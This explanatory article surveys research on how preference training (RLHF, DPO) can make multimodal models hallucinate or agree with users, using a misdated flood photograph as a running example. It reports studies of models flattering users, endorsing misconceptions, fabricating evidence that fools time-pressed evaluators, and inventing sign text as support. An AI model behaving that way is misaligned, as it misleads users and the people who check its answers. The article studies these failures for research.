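# Hallucination driven by human preference in multimodal AI models, and its effect on judging news

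## What is a hallucination driven by human preference?

Multimodal language models, such as Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, take images, video or audio as well as text and answer in text. People use them to describe photographs, answer questions about them and judge whether a news post is genuine. Researchers call a fluent statement in an answer a hallucination if the picture or the facts do not support it. "Hallucination driven by human preference" is not a settled term, and could refer to any of three loosely related explanations for these errors: developers train models towards answers that people like, models go along with whoever is asking, and models share some human weaknesses, such as trust in official sources. Evidence for one explanation often does not support the others.

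An example helps to distinguish them. A photograph shows a flooded street with brown water, a red car submerged up to its windows and two people wading past a bakery. The photograph is genuine but several years old. This week, somebody posts it and claims in the caption that the flood happened a few days ago in a different town. A reader gives the post to a multimodal model and asks whether it is authentic.

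### From picture to answer

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the flood photograph into lists of numbers that capture its visual features. A connector converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for input words. Some connectors are little more than a layer or two of multiplication, while others use a fixed set of learned queries to select what to pass on. The language model then takes the converted picture and the reader's question and produces the answer one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train a few systems, including Gemini, as one piece from the start instead of joining ready-made parts.

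When developers join ready-made parts, the language model has already been trained on a large body of text, far larger than the supply of paired images and text. Multimodal training then happens in stages. In pretraining, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the connector, using images and captions from the web. In instruction tuning, they train on examples that each contain a picture, a request and a good response, and they also adjust some or all of the language model. The quality of these examples varies. For the LLaVA model, a common template, researchers had GPT-4 write the instructions, although it could not interpret the pictures.

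The last stage is preference training, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, call alignment with human preference. It uses pairs of answers to the same question about the same picture, with the better answer marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these marks, then adjust the multimodal model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The marks do not always come from people. Fact-RLHF, which Yu and colleagues describe as the first multimodal RLHF method, used 10,000 human-labelled samples for its reward model, but Silkie, another method in their survey, took its preferences from GPT-4V's evaluations of answers by 12 models.

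Two points in that survey cast doubt on the idea that preference training is to blame for hallucination in general. Researchers first applied preference training to multimodal models to reduce hallucination. And most of the multimodal models that Yu and colleagues considered in 2025 had no preference training after instruction tuning, yet still had problems with truthfulness. Human ratings may still have influenced these models, though, because the language model inside may have gone through preference training on text before developers attached an encoder to it.

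### What counts as a hallucination

Research on text-only models distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the input or the instructions. Work on multimodal models concentrates on faithfulness, specifically on answers that do not match the image. Bai and colleagues sort these answers by what they get wrong about the objects shown. For example, a photo might show two people wading past a bakery on a flooded street, with a red car nearby. Reporting a rescue boat that isn't there is a category error, also called an object hallucination. Calling the car blue is an attribute error, and they put wrong counts in the same category. Saying the two people are inside the car is a relation error, because the model identifies the objects correctly but misstates how they are related.

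Yu and colleagues describe a training set of 1,400 answers that people had refined by hand. Of the hallucinations corrected in this set, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10% attributes, and the rest concerned actions or fell into other categories. These shares give only a rough idea of which types are common, because they depend on which answers the annotators worked on, and they don't show how often a given model hallucinates.

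Another kind of hallucination is an error of fact about the world. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a stress test that alters images and questions, scores this "knowledge" dimension separately from objects. The flood post shows why this separation matters. Suppose the model answers that the photograph shows this week's flood in the town named in the caption. That answer is false, but nothing in the picture contradicts it, because a flooded street shows no date and, without a legible sign, no place name. A test that only compares answers with pictures would miss this error. If the model also cites a street sign bearing the town's name, and there is no such sign, it adds a faithfulness error in support of the factual one.

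People do not notice all of these errors equally. Bai and colleagues point out that human judges mind false statements more than omissions and are less likely to notice a missing object. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how noticeable false statements are. They gave claims about images to 65 volunteers, with five people judging each claim under a 20-second limit. A hallucination counted as obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took over 12 seconds. For example, calling a visibly cloudy sky clear is an obvious hallucination, while calling a boat wooden is an elusive one if the material is hard to determine from the image. Their dataset holds 1,114 obvious and 715 elusive cases. Both groups cover much the same types of claim, so claim type alone does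 not explain why some hallucinations are harder to catch. The trouble with human preference may begin here, because raters can only penalise errors they notice.

### The news task

Judging news asks for more than describing a picture. The model receives an image or video with its text and returns a verdict, authentic or false, and a rationale, meaning the reasons for the verdict. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content and Real-World Evidence* (2026) defines the task for video in the same two parts, a label and an explanation grounded in the content. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of fake-news detection with these models, write it as a search for the most probable pair:

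$$(\hat{y}, \hat{R}) = \arg\max_{y,\,R} P_\theta(y, R \mid x, c, \kappa)$$

Here $x$ is the text and images of the post, $c$ is the claim being judged, and $\kappa$ is outside context, such as a knowledge base or a record of where a photograph came from. The verdict $y$ is 1 for false and 0 for authentic, $R$ is the rationale, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters.

Ai and colleagues require a rationale to be sufficient, meaning that supplying it raises the probability of the verdict by at least a set margin, and faithful, meaning that the model very probably used it. Neither condition requires the rationale to be true. An imaginary street sign could raise the probability of "authentic", and the model could really have relied on it. Their definition guards against this by also requiring grounding, so each reason has to point to a span of text, a video frame or a region of the image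 that somebody can check. A rationale can still be bad when the verdict is correct. For example, a model that labels the flood post false because the bakery looks digitally inserted has reached the right label by luck.

False news reaches the model in several forms. One is altered media. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*, give the example of sharks spliced into a picture of a subway. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) builds its artificial examples by swapping faces, replacing backgrounds and rewriting text. Another form is false text, where the story is invented, whatever picture goes with it. Chen and colleagues cite a report of a woman with 14 children by 14 different fathers. The flood post is a third form, an out-of-context image, which is a genuine picture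 with a false account of its place, time or event.

Real cases are similar. *Perception, Understanding and Reasoning* (Cui, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines a video whose added text describes a freight train from Yiwu in China to London. The engines carry the logo of BNSF, a North American railway. A model that reads the logo and recognizes the company can detect the falsehood from the footage. The flood photograph has no such logo, so it is harder to judge.

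It is also a hard case for the signals in Ai and colleagues' framework. They score a post for signs of tampering, but the photograph has none. They also score conflict between text and image, computed as one minus the similarity of the two in a shared numerical space, but a caption about a flood would probably be similar to a picture of a flood. The remaining score, for manipulative intent, depends on features such as loaded language, which a plain caption need not contain. The framework would then have to rely almost entirely on outside context, such as an older copy of the photograph with its original date.

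### Three meanings of "human preference"

Strictly speaking, a hallucination is driven by human preference only if the model learned it from ratings during preference training. This happens when people, or a model standing in for them, rate false answers above true ones often enough that training makes such answers more likely. For example, raters might have liked a confident and detailed account of the flood without checking the details. To test whether ratings caused an error, researchers can compare a model before and after preference training, or train copies of it on different ratings while keeping everything else the same.

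Evidence from other kinds of training does not necessarily show that human preference drives hallucination. Pang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can leave a model with errors that people find harder to detect, but their own experiments reward answers for matching a reference answer, and nobody rates how pleasing the answers are. If hard-to-detect errors build up under that training too, human preference is not needed to explain them. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* offers more relevant evidence, since the models it examined tend to give the preferred answer even when the image is heavily distorted.

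Sycophancy, by contrast, occurs when the model agrees with what the user has stated, against the evidence of the picture. The reader of the flood post might write "this is from this week, right?" and get a yes. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) classified this as video hallucination, alongside errors that come from relying on background knowledge. Text from sources other than the user can also mislead the model. Cui and colleagues found that models accepted the words a video's creator had laid over the footage. They suggest this happens because pretraining teaches models what content means but not where it came from, so models treat a caption and the original footage as equally credible. When accompanying text overrides the image in this way, researchers commonly call it text dominance or language bias. "Contextual sycophancy" is a looser label that stresses the similarity to yielding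 to a user, even though no user has stated a view. Researchers can test for either behaviour by keeping the picture the same and changing the words.

Such a test shows that the behaviour exists but not what causes it, and the proposed explanations differ. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in multimodal models, attributes it to RLHF, arguing that optimising for likability reinforces agreement. This ties sycophancy directly to the claim about ratings. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) points instead to the way developers build open models in stages. In its comparison, models resisted misleading input from users much better when a written description containing the same answer replaced each image. A general habit of pleasing people, learned from ratings, should show up with both kinds of input, so the gap suggests that how models handle images contributes. Bai and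 colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Instruction-tuning data consist mostly of requests that fit the picture, with few examples where the right response is "no", so models trained on them tend to answer "yes" whatever the request.

Models can also show human-like biases. In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models claims from short videos, along with the name of the channel that posted them, and found that authoritative names made the models more inclined to trust the claims. The flood post would likewise gain credibility if it came from an account that looked like a government agency. Varying the source label is the right way to test for this bias, but the experiment does not examine which stage of training produced it.

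The best evidence on the origins of model biases comes from text-only models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a nudge. The bias patterns grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that instruction data was not their main source.

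Later training still affected the models' biases, and the same kind of training could push a bias in opposite directions. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable, the original instruction tuning had moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment did not include images, and it swapped instruction data rather than preference ratings. It makes pretraining a plausible source of authority bias in multimodal models, since people often defer to official sources in what they write, but it does not rule out that ratings also contribute.

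These meanings overlap in practice. Human ratings could teach a model sycophancy, and could also strengthen a bias it learned in pretraining. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of text models, likewise finds that causes in the data, training and generation of answers interact. But sycophancy and authority bias are behaviours, and showing that a model has them does not establish that it learned them from ratings.

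The similar phrase "preference-induced hallucination", used in *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026), adds to the confusion. In that paper, "preference" refers to the model's tendency, unrelated to human ratings, to rely on one type of input, such as sound, when the answer is in another, such as video.

### What the fake-news papers cite

The fake-news literature does not appear to use the phrase "hallucination driven by human preference". It treats hallucination as a general defect of the models. Chen and colleagues (AAAI 2026), citing earlier studies of text-only models, write that language models invent plausible details, make overconfident assertions and amplify misinformation. The mechanism they name is word-by-word generation, not training on ratings. *CMIE* (2025), which describes a detector for out-of-context images, notes only that hallucination "may affect the detection results" and leaves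 the problem to future work. Ai and colleagues list hallucination among the open problems.

*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of about 20,000 Chinese news items for text-only fact-checking, comes closest to showing a link with human preference. It includes an example of a model that goes along with a piece of misinformation and fabricates an authoritative verification for it. This is sycophancy towards a text, and it is close to what one would fear for the flood post. However, *CANDY* does not identify preference training as the cause. The method of Chen and colleagues cannot do so either, because it only filters out bad rationales from one finished model, Qwen2-VL-72B, and the effect of the ratings cannot be isolated in a single model whose training history is fixed.

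## Why would human ratings reward a false answer?

If raters overlook an error and prefer the false answer even slightly, preference training can turn that small preference into a large change in how the model answers.

### From paired ratings to a trained model

Suppose a reader asks where the flood photograph was taken. One answer is that a street sign in the picture bears the name of the town in the caption. Another is that the picture contains no legible sign, so the location cannot be determined from it. The first answer is confident but false, because the sign does not exist. A developer shows raters both answers and records which one each rater picks.

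To turn these picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater picking answer $A$ over answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(I,q,A) - r(I,q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $I$ is the image and $q$ the question. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a reward model for images by minimising the matching loss, averaged over all rated pairs:

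$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(I,q,y_w) - r(I,q,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The loss falls as chosen answers pull ahead of rejected ones. Truth does not appear anywhere in it. If raters pick a false answer more often than a true one, a perfectly trained reward model will score the false answer higher.

The developer then adjusts the multimodal model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_0$:

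$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(I,q,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Developers add it because reward models are imperfect, and a policy that is free to move anywhere may find answers that score well but that people would judge to be bad. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution for an idealised version of this problem. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For a false answer $F$ and a true answer $T$, this means:

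$$\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(T)} = \frac{\pi_0(F)}{\pi_0(T)} \times e^{(r_F - r_T)/\beta}$$

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect can be. Suppose the raters see only a small version of the photograph, cannot make out any signs, and pick the confident false answer 55% of the time. The score gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the false answer rise by a factor of $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4. If the starting model gave that answer 20% of the time, its odds rise from 0.25 to 1.86, so the trained model gives it about 65% of the time. If the raters can instead enlarge the picture, and so pick the false answer only 45% of the time, the gap becomes about −0.20 and the trained model gives that answer about 3% of the time.

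A fairly small change in the share of raters who check answers carefully can shift the ratings by 10 percentage points. Suppose careless raters pick the false answer 60% of the time and careful raters pick it 10% of the time. If a tenth of the raters are careful, the group picks the false answer 55% of the time. If three tenths are careful, it does so 45% of the time.

The result also depends on the penalty weight and the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the 55% preference raises the false answer's share from 20% to only about 23%. If the starting model almost never gives the false answer, say once in a thousand times, the 7.4-fold rise still leaves it below 1%. Preference training of this kind amplifies errors the model already makes. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, since developers have limited data and computing power. Direct preference optimisation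 starts from the same two formulas, so the same arithmetic and limitation apply to it.

The example so far has had only one false answer, but a model can usually give many, and some are easier to catch than others. Pang and colleagues distinguish obvious hallucinations from elusive ones. Suppose 90% of the model's false answers are elusive, and raters pick each of these over the truth 55% of the time. The other 10% are obvious, such as a rescue boat that isn't there, and raters pick them only 5% of the time. The average score of a false answer is now lower than that of the true one. With a very heavy penalty, training slightly reduces the total share of false answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the total rises from 20% to about 63%, and almost all of the remaining false answers are elusive. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring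 false answers can outweigh the average. A developer who spot-checks the trained model could see fewer obvious mistakes and wrongly conclude that hallucination had gone down.

### Can a false answer survive when raters prefer the truth?

In the two-answer example, the true answer gains ground whenever raters pick it more than half the time. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that hallucination can persist even when the feedback favours truth. In their model, a learner chooses between a fluent false answer and a true one that may be less fluent. The false answer wins approval with probability $p_F$ and the true one with probability $p_T$. The learner confuses fluency with accuracy, in the sense that it treats them as opposite ends of one scale. It assumes that if false answers win approval with probability $\theta$, true ones must win it with probability $1-\theta$.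 It then estimates $\theta$ from its own record:

$$\theta^* = s\,p_F + (1-s)(1-p_T)$$

where $s$ is the share of its past answers that were false. It gives the false answer if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5.

If raters approve the true answer 80% of the time ($p_T$) and the false one 60% of the time ($p_F$), a learner that wrongly assumes the two rates add up to 100% can get stuck on the false answer. If it has only given false answers, it sees 60% approval, infers that the truth would get 40%, and never switches. If it has only told the truth, it infers that falsehood would get 20% and stays truthful. With these rates, it favors the false answer only if more than 75% of its past answers were false. If both rates are below 50%, the learner keeps switching between true and false answers. Truth is the only lasting outcome if $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$, whereas a learner without the mistaken assumption would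 only need $p_T > p_F$.

These assumptions fit preference training poorly. When raters compare the two answers head to head, one wins exactly when the other loses, so $p_F + p_T = 1$ and the learner's supposedly mistaken assumption is correct. The strict condition for truth then becomes the ordinary one, and the additional traps disappear, because they require feedback that can approve both answers, such as a thumbs-up on a single reply.

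Even with that kind of feedback, it isn't clear that training would produce such a learner. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy and strengthens those that score better than expected. A model that starts out with 20% false answers will produce both true and false ones during training, so training can respond directly to the 80% and the 60%. A trap is more plausible if true answers have almost disappeared from the samples, but then a lack of exploration would explain it just as well.

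Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They put a running record of answers and simulated rewards into the prompt, and varied the two approval rates over a ten-by-ten grid. As predicted, the models were reliably honest where only honesty had a high approval rate, and switched most where neither answer did. However, a model could produce a similar pattern by following a much simpler rule, which is to repeat whatever has mostly won approval and otherwise try the alternative. The experiment also involved no training and no images. Its prompts contained users' factual errors, so it tested whether models agreed with users or corrected them. The theoretical result about hallucination is the result about sycophancy with the terms relabelled. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that image models get stuck in the way the theory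 describes.

### Evidence from text models

The most direct evidence on whether real ratings ever favour falsehood comes from research on sycophancy in text models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 rated pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features. With everything else equal, a single feature shifted an answer's chance of being picked by up to about six percentage points, so the invented 55% above is not unrealistic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. One weakness is that GPT-4 did the labelling,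 so any falsehood GPT-4 missed would have counted as truthful.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared convincing answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human ratings, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

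These rates are for unusually persuasive falsehoods, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Still, bare corrections did poorly, which is worrying for the flood post, where the honest answer is often a short, unsatisfying statement that the picture doesn't show when or where it was taken.

Optimising for these scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. One measure was how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This fell when Sharma and colleagues sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

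Shapira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. The average change in sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The reward models tested gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training generally teaches models to endorse falsehoods.

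In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages at different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. This suggests that the behaviour comes from post-training, but post-training includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference optimisation, so human ratings may not be the source.

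Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the worry about undetected errors, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from people's general chat preferences. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. In a programming version, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but there the reward came from passing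 two simple tests, which stood in for human judgement.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind these numbers for their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model had never seen the stories, and that the model in training saw them cut so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Because the model could not be reliably right and was not rewarded for it, training could improve little except how convincing its answers sounded. They re-ran the setting with the general reward model, but gave both models the story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

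The critics did not repeat the human study, and they re-ran only one of the three settings. When they cut the text again while keeping the newer model, accuracy was near chance, but the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, did not return. So missing text may not be the whole explanation. The critique seriously weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' work still shows what can happen when the judge lacks the evidence needed to check an answer, a narrower point that is quite relevant to news.

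OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from a deployed product, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Before launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

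OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated, and its account concerns flattery and emotional validation more than factual errors. But unlike in paid annotation, the person who gives a thumbs-up rating is also the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because the rater may share the misconception in the question. For example, a reader who already believes the flood post has little reason to press thumbs-down when told that it is authentic.

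### What carries over to images

The same formulas work for images, but an image reward model must also interpret the picture. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 with Fact-RLHF, an early method. They spent about $3,000 collecting human preferences and told crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, considering helpfulness only if neither answer contained any. (In RLHF-V, a later method, people correct the false passages instead.) Sun's team built the reward model from the same kind of multimodal model they were trying to improve, so it had similar trouble relating text to pictures. It sometimes missed hallucinations, and the policy earned higher rewards by producing longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

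To address this, they gave the reward model more information: five captions of the image for general questions, and written reasons for the correct answer for some others. They also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The table compares versions of their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers for hallucination, and POPE tests whether the model can tell if particular objects are in the picture. Higher scores are better on all three.

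| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Plain RLHF made the answers look better but neither improved nor worsened the hallucination score, so this result does not show that preference training causes hallucination. The raters' instructions put accuracy first, so the problem did not come from raters liking falsehoods. The reward apparently left out much of what they knew about the pictures.

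The improvement from 1.8 to 2.1 is modest, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it, so the length penalty may account for some of the gain.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that the remedy was incomplete. Asked where a photograph was taken, the trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston and cited a large sign giving the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which would identify the city but not the airport. If that slogan is what the sign says, the model made up the text it cited as evidence. The paper presents the answer as an example of greater helpfulness, and a rater could understandably agree.

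Captions are also a risky aid for judging news. The captions in Fact-RLHF came from datasets where they were meant to describe the image or explain an answer. In the flood post, the caption is the false part, so a reward model that treated it as fact would reward the model for repeating the wrong town.

The text results probably overstate the danger for simple visual errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, whereas someone rating a description of the flood can see almost at once that there is no rescue boat. The text results seem more applicable to the hard-to-spot errors that Pang and colleagues collected, though judgements of single claims show only what raters might miss, not which of two answers they would choose. A direct test would have people who can check the details and people who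 cannot rate the same answers, then train a separate copy of one image model on each group's ratings. Neither Sun and colleagues' study nor the text studies made that comparison.

The date and place of the flood are harder to check. Without outside evidence, even a careful rater can only judge how convincing the answer sounds, much like the reward model that had no access to the story.

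## Why can preference training teach a model to ignore the image?

Careful raters solve only part of the problem. Even if they check every answer against the photograph, the training data records only which answer they picked, not why. If the better answers also differ in wording from the worse ones, the model can learn to tell them apart by wording and ignore the image.

### How the loss can fall without the image

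Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the multimodal model's own probabilities as scores. Solving the earlier formula for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to one question about one image. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers, which leaves this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid I,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid I,q)}\right)$$

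As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The quantity inside the large brackets, called the margin, grows when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss falls as the margin grows.

The image appears in every term, so it may seem that the model has to use it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a decomposition that helps to explain why it doesn't. They split the model's preference between the two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image:

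$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid I,q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)}_{\text{added by the image}}, \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

The starting model stays fixed, so training widens the margin by increasing this sum. The loss is the same whichever part grows.

Suppose the training data include the flood photograph and a request to describe it. The preferred answer mentions brown water, a red car submerged up to its windows and two people wading past a bakery. The rejected answer is "a flooded street". Both are true, and the rater chose the first for its detail. Now suppose the model learns to give detailed answers in general. This raises the detailed answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the short answer's by 5, whatever the picture. The log-probabilities in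 the table are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Image | Stage | Detailed answer | Short answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood photograph | Before training | −40 | −12 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Flood photograph | After training | −35 | −17 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Blank | Before training | −60 | −15 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Blank | After training | −55 | −20 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The detailed answer is much less likely with the blank image, since nothing there suggests a red car. But it is less likely by the same factor before and after training, so the loss falls as much as it does with the photograph. A model that had learned to check the picture could also reach a loss of 0.313 on the photograph. Its margin on the blank image would be close to zero, but ordinary preference data contain no blank images, so the training loss would not distinguish the two models. The habit of giving detail would also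 raise the probability of an equally detailed answer that includes a rescue boat.

Once the model has learned such a shortcut, it learns less from the pair. The strength of the training signal is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and less than 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the model already separates the two answers by their wording, little signal remains to teach it to use the image.

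The shortcut stops working if the short answer is preferred in other pairs. With one pair of each kind, the habit in the table would give losses of 0.313 and 1.313, an average of 0.81, worse than the starting value. If the text doesn't indicate which answer is preferred, the model can only do better by using the image or memorising the examples.

### Training with the images removed

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 of Silkie's GPT-4V-labelled preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model an "unconditional preference", meaning a preference between answers that does not depend on the image.

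The result suggests that the images contributed little to what Bunny learned from those pairs. It does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models learn from images during training and whether they use them when answering. It used reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry questions with their diagrams raised its accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, from a starting point of 17.5%. Replacing the diagrams with plain grey canvases during training still raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey canvases produced nearly four fifths of the gain from training with diagrams. But when grey canvases also replaced the diagrams at test, the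 smaller model's gains shrank to less than two points under both kinds of training. So a model can improve without learning anything from images and still depend on them when it answers.

To make the image matter during training, Wang and colleagues added a second comparison to the DPO loss. It keeps the preferred answer the same and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid I,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I',q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid I',q)}\right)$$

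Here $I'$ is a degraded image, by default a random crop of up to 20% of the original. In the flood example, the habit of giving detail adds 5 to the answer's log-probability with either image, so the increases cancel and this loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only if training raises the answer's log-probability more with the original image than with the degraded one.

They also added an anchor, a term that penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. Plain DPO allows this drop because the margin between the two answers can still grow if the rejected one becomes less likely by a larger factor.

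The table shows results for Bunny and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The MMHal-Bench score runs from zero to six, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before DPO | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 |
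| LLaVA, before DPO | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 |

Plain DPO increased LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench but reduced it on Object HalBench. mDPO did better than plain DPO on both benchmarks. Domain experts also compared answers from Bunny trained with each method, and they preferred the plain DPO answer on only 11% of questions.

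The image comparison explains only part of the improvement. Adding it alone raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.28 to 2.50, adding the anchor alone raised it to 2.36, and adding both raised it to 2.96. Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects present in AMBER's pictures (67.4%, compared with 74.1% under plain DPO), so it may have avoided some errors by saying less.

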